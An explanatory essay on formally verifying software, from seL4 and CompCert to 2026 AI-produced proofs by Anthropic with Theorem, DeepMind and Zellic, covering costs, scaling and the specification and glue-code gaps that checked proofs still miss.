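seL4's developers had to extend the proofs to each new type of processor. The first confidentiality proof, finished in 2012, was for 32-bit Arm processors. The proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, followed nine years later, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021). In the summer of 2026 the company Proofcraft, founded by leaders of the original project, completed it for AArch64, the widely used 64-bit Arm design. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* describes the result as the last step in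 proving that seL4 isolates applications on these processors.

Barry (2026), of Proofcraft, explained at the seL4 Summit that the new proof had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point registers. The contents of these registers can stay in the hardware when the kernel switches from one program to another. If the kernel failed to deal with them, the second program might read a number left by the first, so the team needed new proof techniques for these registers.

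seL4's proofs do not seem to extend to machine code on AArch64. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists machine-code verification only for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, so the compiler would remain in the trusted base on AArch64.

Changes to the kernel can be expensive too. The table gives examples from the 2014 paper, in working time for one person.

| Change to seL4 | Making the change | Redoing the proof |
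|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | 1 day | about a week |
| Redesigned scheduling | no figure | 9 months |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | no figure | about 1 year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 years |

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. The reply permissions affected less than 5% of the code, but they made the kernel create and delete capabilities in the middle of other operations. Many invariants had relied on this never happening, and some no longer held.

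These figures help explain why people rarely prove software that changes quickly. curl changes about 11 times a day. If every change affected proved code and needed two and a half days of proof work, curl would need about 28 people just to keep its proof current. But the seL4 team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the proved code, and fixing such bugs takes up much of the maintenance of most programs.

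By March 2026 the proofs of the seL4 kernel had grown to more than a million lines, but they covered only the kernel running on a single processor core, and people were still extending them to features that many users want. The version of seL4 for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks, such as cars, got its first correctness proof in 2026, on RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes that proof as years in the making.

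### What a correct compiler preserves

The seL4 team checks what a compiler did to one particular program, whereas Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France set out to prove their compiler, CompCert, correct for every program. CompCert translates C in a series of passes, each making a limited change. Leroy's team proved that the passes preserve the program's behaviour and checked the proof in Rocq. The passes join together much as the levels of seL4's proof do.

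A compiler must preserve a program's observable behaviour, such as what it prints and whether it stops, but it can remove or rearrange steps to make the program faster. CompCert guarantees that if a C program's behaviour is well defined, the compiled program behaves in a way that the C program allows.

The word "allows" is necessary because C leaves some decisions to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, for example, the compiler may call either function first. If each function prints a letter, either order is correct.

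The condition that behaviour is well defined matters even more for security. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including writing past the end of an array. When the parser with the 64-byte buffer receives a message with a declared length of 65 bytes, CompCert guarantees nothing about the result. A verified compiler therefore doesn't repair vulnerable C code. But if someone has proved that a C program has no undefined behaviour and always gives the right output, CompCert guarantees that the compiled program also always gives the right output.

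### Testing compilers with random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums, which are numbers calculated from the program's variables at the end of each run. If two compilers produced the same checksum and a third did not, the third was probably wrong.

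This works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The programs Csmith generates must therefore avoid undefined behaviour and not depend on choices that C leaves open. Csmith ensures this partly by analysing each program while writing it and partly by adding checks, for example around arithmetic that might overflow.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in GCC, LLVM and commercial compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The compiled function returned true, as it would if 255 were misread as −1, which has the same eight bits. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which holds up a release.

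CompCert also had bugs, some of which made it silently produce wrong code, but they were in its unproved parts. Yang and colleagues note that proofs usually leave out parts treated as details, such as parsers and libraries. All the other compilers had errors in their middle stages, where optimisation takes place, but CompCert had none there. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time devoted to the search.

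This is some of the best evidence that proof prevents bugs in practice. The testers had not built CompCert, they used the same tool on every compiler, and the errors they found were where a sceptic would expect them. But Csmith could not generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or memory allocated at run time, so it could not find errors in how a compiler handles them. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong.

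Bug hunting also greatly improved the other compilers. By the time the paper appeared, developers had fixed most of the bugs it reported in GCC and LLVM. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a wrong translation. For the kinds of program that Csmith generates, years of testing and repair had brought LLVM close to the result that CompCert's proof achieved in 2011. The testing gives no comparable assurance about other kinds of program, while CompCert's proof covers all C programs within its specification. As Regehr observes, though, confidence in the proof still depends on whether the formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

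### Cryptography in everyday use

Verified cryptography has reached far more people than verified kernels. The US company Galois has proved properties of cryptographic code, including parts of Amazon's AWS LibCrypto, that protects the data of hundreds of millions of users. Dodds (2022) reports in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* that experienced engineers needed about nine person-months to verify two algorithms in that library, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384. AES-256-GCM encrypts data and protects it against tampering, and SHA-384 computes a short fingerprint of a file or message.

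Cryptographic algorithms are well suited to proof because they are small and self-contained, and mathematicians have usually published an exact description of what they should compute. That description rarely changes, even when programmers rewrite the code to make it faster. A mistake in a cryptographic library can expose everyone who uses it, so its owners are willing to pay for more than ordinary testing.

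Galois worked on code that was already in use and could not change it much. Dodds found verifying such code far harder than verifying code written to be verified, mainly because programmers had spent years optimising it for speed. Each optimisation needs its own small proof that the fast version gives the same answer as the simple one. Programs called solvers complete most of these proofs automatically, but a few difficult ones take most of the effort.

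The extra work made adoption easy. Amazon's customers already had the library, so they didn't have to install a new operating system or learn a new language. Galois also built the proofs into the tests that run whenever a programmer changes the code. One set had run this way for more than four years, through hundreds of changes.

The proofs usually have to finish within an hour, and often within 20 minutes, so that programmers aren't left waiting. A small change to the code can also break a proof even though the code is still correct. Dodds warns that programmers will probably switch off a proof that holds up a release for no good reason.

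Galois's guarantees are narrower than seL4's. Some of its proofs assume a fixed data size or a fixed number of repetitions, and code that calls the library incorrectly can still cause problems.

### Why so few programs have proofs

Size is the biggest obstacle. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 100 times the work, or 1,100 person-years instead of 11. If developers could split the program into ten independent parts, the total would fall to 110 person-years, but the parts of real programs depend on each other and need extra specifications for their connections. seL4 itself was hard to split because many of its functions rely on one another.

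Some attempts on larger or less suitable software failed. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles finished most of the specification of a secure Unix kernel but only 20% of the proofs, after five person-years. A later German project, Verisoft-XT, set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, but instead demonstrated its techniques on a much smaller, idealised program.

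The seL4 team designed the kernel to avoid much of this difficulty. Device drivers run outside the kernel. The kernel does almost all its work without interruption, so the team rarely had to consider what might happen halfway through an operation. The programmers also gave up some features of C, such as calling functions through pointers. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about, and this probably saved time even without counting the proof. A team that starts with an existing program can't make most of these choices without rewriting it.

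Proof has slowed the seL4 kernel only a little in normal use. In 2014 its verified code for passing a message took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the team's best unverified version. Verifying an earlier version had revealed several rare errors, and the checks added to fix them slowed the code. The design had a larger effect on how quickly the kernel could respond to urgent events. The team could guarantee a response to an interrupt only within 481 microseconds, and estimated that about 60 would be possible if it didn't have to prove the code.

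Missing features have probably held seL4 back more than its speed has. It has no file system, networking or drivers of its own, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most of the successful products built on it came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Newer systems built on seL4 supply many of the missing parts, and the carmaker NIO has used the kernel in its electric cars since 2024. But a company that runs its business on Linux or Windows can't simply switch to seL4.

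Writing software in a safer programming language can make it easier to prove correct. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 project, describes Cogent, a memory-safe language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the original program. People then only have to prove that the original program does what they want. For two functions of a file system written in Cogent, that proof took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The functions totalled only 500 lines, so the saving may not hold for larger programs. The project's file systems also put about twice as much load on the processor as ordinary C versions.

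The post predicted that within a few years verified software would cost no more than ordinary software. Ten years later, Heiser still thought the mostly manual effort behind seL4 could be justified only for software that many systems can reuse.

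## Can AI prove existing software safe at an affordable price?

AI models can now prove that, under certain conditions, an ordinary library not designed for proof will not crash or misuse memory. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a large set of such proofs in October 2026, and the security firm Zellic and Google DeepMind followed with related work within three weeks. The price already looks affordable for small libraries. Whether it would be affordable for most of the software people use depends mainly on how the cost grows with a program's size.

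### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing specifications by using the fuzz entry points in OSS-Fuzz. Each entry point implies that the test program should finish normally whatever bytes it receives. Claude had to prove this for every input below 64 MB.

The team compiled each entry point, together with the library it tests, into a program for RISC-V processors. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the theorem rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a check that a programmer puts in the code to stop the program if something unexpected happens. Each theorem has roughly this form:

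> For every input *d* shorter than 64 MB, running the program *B* on *d* ends in a normal exit.

*B* is the exact machine code of the test program. "Running" means executing in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the parts of Linux the program uses. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all.

A proof can cover them because a program handles long inputs by repeating the same few instructions. This simplified RISC-V code reads a message one byte at a time:

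```
loop: bgeu a1, a2, done    # leave if position >= length
      add  t0, a0, a1      # work out the next byte's address
      lbu  t1, 0(t0)       # read that byte
      addi a1, a1, 1       # move on by one position
      j    loop            # start again
```

Here `a0` holds the address of the first byte, `a1` the current position and `a2` the length of the message. The prover has to find an invariant, a fact that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The invariant here is that the position is never greater than the length. That is true at the start, when the position is 0. If the first instruction doesn't leave the loop, the position must be less than the length, so the program reads a byte inside the message. Adding one then makes the position at most the length, so the invariant still holds. The prover examines each instruction only once, but the proof covers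 messages of any length.

A real program has many loops, and their invariants must also describe where the rest of the program's data is. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Reasoning about machine code avoids having to trust the compiler. Nobody has to rewrite the library in a language made for proof either, and OpenNET considers this the method's main advantage.

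### Conditions on the proofs

The model covers only programs with a single thread. Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory. If another thread could change the length of the message between the check and the read, the argument about the loop would fail.

Each program is also static, meaning the compiler puts the library, the test and the supporting C functions into one file. Most programs instead load shared libraries when they start, using whichever versions are on the machine. A proof about a static program covers every instruction that will run, because they are all in the file.

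Because the memory budget is fixed, a proof that cJSON never crashes needs a limit on how deeply its input can be nested. cJSON is a small C library that reads JSON, a text format that web services use to exchange data. JSON lists can contain other lists, so an input under 64 MB could consist of 60 million opening brackets. A parser that calls itself once for each bracket would run out of memory. cJSON already has such a limit and rejects input nested more than 1,000 levels deep.

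The proofs also apply only to RISC-V processors, which few people use to run these libraries. RISC-V is convenient for proof because its basic instruction set has only around 50 instructions. But C code can behave differently on other processors. For example, whether a plain `char` can be negative depends on the platform, so a byte with the value 200 normally remains 200 on RISC-V but becomes −56 on Intel and AMD processors. If a library uses that byte as an index into a table with 256 entries, the Intel version reads memory before the start of the table, while the RISC-V version reads inside it. A proof about the RISC-V version would be valid even though the Intel version had a memory error. Most C code behaves the same way on both, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence, though not proof, that the Intel version is safe.

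### 239 entry points

In a few weeks, Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The accepted proofs total about 180 million lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) also reports this figure. Keles writes that Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq for the project, which presumably includes failed attempts. If so, Claude discarded more than four lines for every line it kept.

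Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 7,000 entry points from roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. The 239 are only about 3% of that number, and probably not a random sample. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove. Those programs may well be larger or more complicated than the ones it did prove. If so, the successes are weak evidence about the remaining 97%.

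cJSON shows what one of these proofs looks like. The library code in question is 391 lines of C, and its proof is about 630,000 lines long. Only about a tenth of the proof is about cJSON itself. The rest presumably deals mostly with other code in the static program, such as the functions that allocate memory and copy text.

| Code | Lines of C | Lines of proof | Proof per line of C |
|---|---|---|---|
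| seL4 kernel, by hand | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| cJSON's own part | 391 | about 63,000 | about 160 |
| cJSON with everything else in the program | 391 | about 630,000 | about 1,600 |

By this measure Claude's proof is 70 times as long as seL4's, or seven times if we count only the part about cJSON. The last row exaggerates the difference because it counts proofs about the supporting code but not the supporting code itself. Also, seL4's proof was about C while Claude's was about machine code, and a line of C usually becomes several machine instructions. Finally, people who write proofs by hand have a strong reason to keep them short, while a model can easily repeat nearly the same argument hundreds of times.

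The longer proof also establishes much less. The cJSON theorem would still hold if the parser read every number wrongly, whereas the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Line count is therefore a poor measure of a proof's worth. It doesn't measure the burden on people either, since Rocq checks the proof.

Claude also proved some stronger statements. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. It also wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. The proof cannot establish that this description is accurate, so the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and on CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were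 in edge cases that the team already knew about.

### Bugs that stop a proof

While attempting the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and some of the others were logic errors.

A proof attempt can expose a bug by failing, as with the unpatched parser and its 64-byte buffer. Its advantage over fuzzing is greatest when only unusual input triggers the error. For example, a parser might count the items in a file with a 16-bit number, which returns to 0 after 65,535. If the parser uses that count to reserve memory, a file with 65,540 items gets room for four. A fuzzer that mostly generates short inputs may never produce such a file. But a proof has to show that the number of items stays below 65,536, and the attempt fails because nothing in the code guarantees this.

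Anthropic and Theorem also tried programs with seven planted bugs, and random testing missed five of them. Seven bugs are too few for a reliable comparison, and the result depends on how well the researchers hid them. The case for proof doesn't rest on this sample, because a program that Claude has proved can't contain a bug that crashes it, as long as the trusted base is sound. Such a bug can, however, stop Claude from finishing the proof.

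A proof can fail even when the code has no bug. The invariant may be too weak, or the model may have missed a step that a better prover would find. To check whether there is a real bug, the model can try to construct an input that triggers the suspected error and run the program on it.

Ordinary bug hunting covers far more software for the same effort. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of the roughly 7,000 entry points, about 29 times as many as the proofs covered. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds on a five-level scale and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. But this search doesn't guarantee that the programs that didn't crash are safe.

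Trying to prove something can also reveal mistakes before any code exists. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Monad blockchain rule meant to ensure that users can pay their transaction fees. The developers began modeling it in Rocq when they had only a written description. Within a few weeks they found a bug, a balance check that considered only the sender. A fuzzer couldn't have found it then, because there was no program to run. After the programmers wrote the C++ function for these checks, the team proved that it matched the model.

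Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model is useful even if nobody completes the proof. For instance, a fuzzer can compare the program's output with the model's to detect wrong answers as well as crashes.

Claude changed some libraries to remove their bugs, so the proofs for those libraries are about the changed versions. A user's copy of one of these libraries has the proved behaviour only if the maintainer accepts Claude's change and the user installs it. Anthropic is publishing proofs only for programs that needed no changes, presumably to keep attackers from learning about unfixed flaws.

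### DeepMind's proofs about Signal

Google DeepMind proved much more about a single important library, libsignal, which contains the encryption protocol of the messaging service Signal. Libsignal is written largely in Rust, so memory errors were already less of a concern than mistakes in the logic.

Suppose the protocol requires a phone to delete each message's key after use, but the program doesn't. Every message still arrives and decrypts correctly, and the program never crashes. But somebody who steals the phone can use the old keys to read old messages. A fuzzer, the Rust compiler and a proof that the program never crashes would all miss this error.

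*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind's system handles such properties. One AI agent writes the specification in Lean with human guidance. A formal model defines what each instruction does on AArch64 processors, which most phones have. Other agents then search for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the specification people approved, so an agent can't succeed by proving something easier.

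The proofs cover two parts of Signal's protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people first agree on a secret key, using one method that is secure against ordinary computers and another that should also resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as the conversation continues. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy means that an attacker can't learn the key from the handshake.
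- Authentication means that the other party is who they claim to be.
- Forward secrecy means that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes secret again some time after a theft, once the two sides have exchanged new keys.

They used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is unbreakable without the key, and covers everything an attacker could do by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. A computational proof is more realistic. It treats messages as strings of bits and shows that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of success, provided certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

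The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, although Kohli and Chaudhuri put it at "over three million" in the announcement. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but three times as long as the seL4 kernel. An error in those lines could make a valid proof meaningless, and reading them properly would take an expert weeks.

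*AlphaProof Code* (Schock 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. It also describes a test in which DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the library. In both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. That is stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which might only reflect the limits of the prover. But two old bugs are too few to show how often the system would find a new one, and the agents might have learned about them in training.

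The proofs don't cover all of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind compiled a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs therefore don't cover group chats or the Signal app itself. The compiler may also produce different machine code when it builds the library for a phone. But the library's source code was unmodified, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the actual code of a widely used implementation.

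### Zellic's proof for ordinary PCs

Neither project covered x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof about a complete x86 Linux program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The companies started in mid-September 2026 and published at the end of October.

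x86 has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, and glibc does a lot of work before a program's own code begins. Even a very simple C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as it would on RISC-V with musl, the smaller C library in Anthropic's proofs. For example, both libraries have a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version has 14 instructions on RISC-V, four of which are branches. The glibc version for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and uses special instructions that handle many bytes at once.

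The glibc library contains several versions of this function and chooses one to suit the processor. Zellic's proof therefore assumes the exact processor model of the company's test machine, because a different model might run different code. It also assumes, among other things, that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

The theorem covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the main function must end in a specified way. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, but it limits what the program may do before crashing, such as what it may print.

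This is a much smaller result than 123 libraries, and Leip calls the release a research preview. It matters mainly for future costs, because the processor model and the proofs about glibc's start-up can be reused for many programs, so the next proof should need less new work. Like Anthropic's model, Zellic's covers only static, single-threaded programs, and most x86 software is neither.

### Where the money goes

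Expert time used to be nearly the whole cost of verification. At $200,000 a year per engineer, the nine person-months Galois spent on two of Amazon's cryptographic algorithms would cost $150,000. Models have gradually reduced the need for that labour. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed him as a "project manager" for the whole proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with months by hand.

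In an earlier Theorem project, *lf-lean*, models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on Rocq into Lean and proved that each translation was faithful. The models completed 97% unaided. Staff spent about two person-days on six extremely hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people 2.75 years of work.

Human effort stayed low because a program generated the correctness rule for each of the 1,276 translations, so nobody had to define correctness for each one. The fuzz entry points served the same purpose for the 123 libraries. When a rule already exists or a machine can produce it, human effort hardly rises with the number of proofs. DeepMind could not rely on either for Signal, because no test program defines forward secrecy.

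The remaining cost is mostly model use, which companies charge for by the token, a fragment of a word or of code. If a line of proof takes 15 tokens and a million tokens of output cost $25, writing the final cJSON proof would cost about $240. If Claude also discarded as many lines for cJSON as Keles's figure implies for the whole project, the cost would be about $1,300. The model also has to read code and error messages and reason between attempts, which could easily multiply the cost several times. But even $10,000 is less than an expert's pay for a month.

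The model with the cheapest tokens doesn't necessarily produce the cheapest proofs. If a stronger model's tokens cost five times as much but it needs only a tenth as many because fewer attempts fail, the proof costs half as much. Any cost estimate based on one model is therefore likely to be out of date within months, and most likely too high.

Reusing proofs could save even more. If each of the 239 programs needed as much proof as cJSON, the total would be about 150 million lines, not far from the actual 180 million. If the programs had shared one set of proofs about their common code, and each had added only 63,000 lines of its own, the total would have been about 16 million. cJSON may not be typical, but the comparison suggests that Claude either proved much of the common code again for each program or copied the proofs with small changes. If it proved the code again each time, reuse could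 save a lot.

Writing new code for proof may sometimes be cheaper than verifying old code. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptographic library that AI models wrote entirely in assembly language, the readable form of machine code. It includes every algorithm that a popular Python cryptography package uses, in versions for six processor families. Its developers used Lean to prove that each version computes the right result and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data. Galois had found it hard to verify old code that programmers had optimised for speed. Here the models could optimise freely, because a new proof would show whether the faster version was still right. As with any rewrite, though, users have to adopt a new library.

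Owners can also use the old code as the specification for a faster version. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions a case in which Aristotle, an AI agent from Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. Google's comparison of old and new image decoders also used the old code as the standard, but it covered only the inputs Google tried.

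### From one library to a hundred thousand packages

Theorem estimates that proving OpenSSL, presumably for the same kind of no-crash property, would cost about $220,000. OpenSSL has roughly half a million lines of C, so that comes to about 44 cents a line. The seL4 team put its cost at $362 a line in 2014, though for a far stronger guarantee. Translating C libraries into Rust would cost $1 a line under the Great Refactor proposal, more than twice Theorem's estimate.

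The company has also projected a cost of $134 million for most of the Nix software collection, which has more than 100,000 packages for Linux and macOS. That is about the price of 600 libraries like OpenSSL. If "most" means 80,000 packages, the average package would cost about $1,700, less than 1% of the price of OpenSSL. That average is possible because many packages are tiny, but the collection also includes web browsers, databases and compilers.

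These large programs make the projection very sensitive to how cost grows with size. A program 30 times as large as OpenSSL would cost $6.6 million if cost rises in proportion to size. If cost rises with the square of size, the same program would cost $198 million, more than Theorem's projection for the entire collection.

There are good reasons to expect the effort of no-crash proofs to grow closer to proportionally with the size of the code. A prover can often check one function at a time and summarise it for the functions that call it. Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of size refers to the specification, and "the program never crashes" is equally short for a small library and a browser. However, many of seL4's invariants described data shared across the whole kernel, and a browser has far more shared data than cJSON. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*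 treats verifying projects with over a million lines as a high-risk bet that would need major advances in AI.

The method also may not apply to most packages. Anthropic's test collection from OSS-Fuzz covers about 1,000 projects, or roughly one for every hundred Nix packages. Models can write more entry points, but a proof is useful only if the entry point uses the library as real programs do. Large programs also tend to use several threads, which the Anthropic model doesn't support. Extending it would be a one-time job, but every proof about a threaded program would also be harder.

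The projection is more believable if proofs can be reused across packages. Many packages use the same few libraries for compression, encryption and text, so one proof of a compression library could support proofs of thousands of packages. But the library proof must cover everything those packages need from it, and a theorem that one test program doesn't crash is too narrow.

Proofs also need updating as packages change. A proof about machine code applies to one exact sequence of bytes, and a new compiler version can change those bytes even when the source code stays the same. Nix labels each build according to everything that went into it, which would help users tell whether a proof matches their copy. If a package has four releases a year and each proof update costs a tenth of the original price, keeping OpenSSL proved would cost $88,000 a year, and keeping the whole collection proved would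 cost $54 million a year.

Fixing the bugs that Claude finds while writing the proofs could cost more than the proofs themselves. Even one bug per package would give maintainers 80,000 fixes to review. At the Great Refactor proposal's figure of $3,000 per repair, these would cost $240 million. Models could lower that cost by writing the patches, but maintainers would still have to review them, and they already have thousands of Anthropic's reports waiting.

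These uncertainties all matter less for a short list of libraries. Dodds recommends using verification against the most critical threats to a system. By Theorem's estimate, proofs for a hundred libraries the size of OpenSSL would cost $22 million, or $220 million if the estimate is ten times too low.

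## What can a checked proof still miss?

Verified programs still have bugs. Researchers usually find them in the specification, in a false assumption about the machine, or in unproved code nearby, and very rarely in the proved logic.

The most thorough evidence comes from distributed systems, programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months reading and testing the code and found 16 bugs.

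| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A half-written log entry crashes the server at every restart |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 | A crash of the prover counts as success |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carries out a request twice passes |
| Proved protocol | 0 | |

The protocol is the set of rules the computers use to agree on the order of requests, and programmers often get it wrong. In a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. Those systems are much larger and have many more users than the verified ones, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

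### Specifications that are too weak or wrong

Suppose a client asks a server to add one to a counter, gets no answer and sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeat and increase the counter only once. IronFleet's server did so, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the handling of repeats, and the altered server still passed verification.

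IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They had proved linearizability, which roughly means that the copies together behave like one server handling one request at a time. In their view, this guarantee doesn't cover repeated requests, and they noted that in a code comment. Many programmers using such a system would expect the guarantee to cover them.

A specification can also state the wrong thing. libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust from the company Cryspen, which has verified parts of it with a proof tool called F*. The library includes ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shrinks some numbers to *d* bits and later scales them back up. To scale up a number *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do the rounding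 by adding half the divisor and dropping the remainder:

> (3329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down

The specification in libcrux added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, instead of half of 2^*d*. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0 the standard gives 0, but the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", traces the mistake to August 2024. The Rust code had the right formula, so users got correct results. A proof that the code matched this specification should therefore have failed, but the build accepted that step without checking it.

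### False assumptions about the machine and the network

Chapar's proof assumed that every message between servers arrives once. The program sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. Suppose one server sends another a message setting a price to 10, then a message setting it to 12. If the network then delivers the first message again, the price goes back to 10. A lost message was worse, because the receiving server could then reject later updates that depended on it.

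Verdi had a similar problem with memory. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another had to list the requests the first had missed. The function that built the list came from proved code, but it called itself once per entry until it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls, and the server crashed. Verdi's proof did not cover how much memory the function needed, whereas Anthropic's recent no-crash theorems include a memory budget.

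The model of the processor can be wrong too. libcrux also implements ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, using special Intel instructions, and F* relies entirely on a written description of what they do. One definition multiplied *x* by itself instead of by *y*, so 3 times 5 came out as 9. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) concludes that every proof that relies on this definition is unsound.

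The practical damage may be smaller, because the developers had hidden the definition from the prover and given it a list of facts about multiplication to assume instead. Those facts describe true multiplication, which is what the processor does, so a proof that uses only the facts could still be right about the real machine. But the facts contradict the definition, and a prover can derive any statement from a contradiction, including that faulty code is correct.

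### Unproved code around the proof

Verdi's server started a new command at each line break but didn't check clients' text for line breaks. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and the proved core would correctly carry out both.

libcrux had a flaw of this kind that affected real results. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), some Arm machines lack an instruction that the library relies on, and an unverified substitute received its arguments wrongly. Programs on those machines computed wrong shared keys and invalid signatures. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, also reports a mismatch between versions for different processors that made decryption fail in Signal.

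A small amount of unproved code can cause most of the errors in a verified library. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of code from proved source and add 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. The developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code.

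Other unproved code determines whether a proof counts as checked. An IronFleet script stopped reading the verifier's report at the error count and missed a later line saying that the prover had crashed. The download also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. Together, these mistakes made IronFleet's tools approve every program, even one that asserted something false. In libcrux, the build skipped slow proofs by default. One skipped proof relied on the claim that every 12-bit number fits in a single bit, but the project's documentation listed the module containing that proof as fully verified.

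Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in reply to an earlier Symbolic Software post that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He stressed that libcrux is young, that only some of its modules have proofs, and that a verified library needs review and testing as much as any other. Symbolic Software answered by citing the specification errors. Kobeissi's final count is 13 flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

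Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which has an interest here because it audits cryptographic software, but Cryspen has fixed several of the flaws. None of the four errors in specifications and proofs made the running program give a wrong answer, which supports Bhargavan. However, the errors show that Cryspen claimed more in its documentation than its build had checked. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptography but thought Amazon managed them better, by running its proofs and stating clearly what they cover.

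### Timing

A program can return the right answer every time and still reveal a secret through how long it takes. Suppose a server compares a guess with a secret 16-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. A guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 4,096 in total, instead of up to 3 × 10^38. A proof does not rule out this attack if its specification covers only the server's answers.

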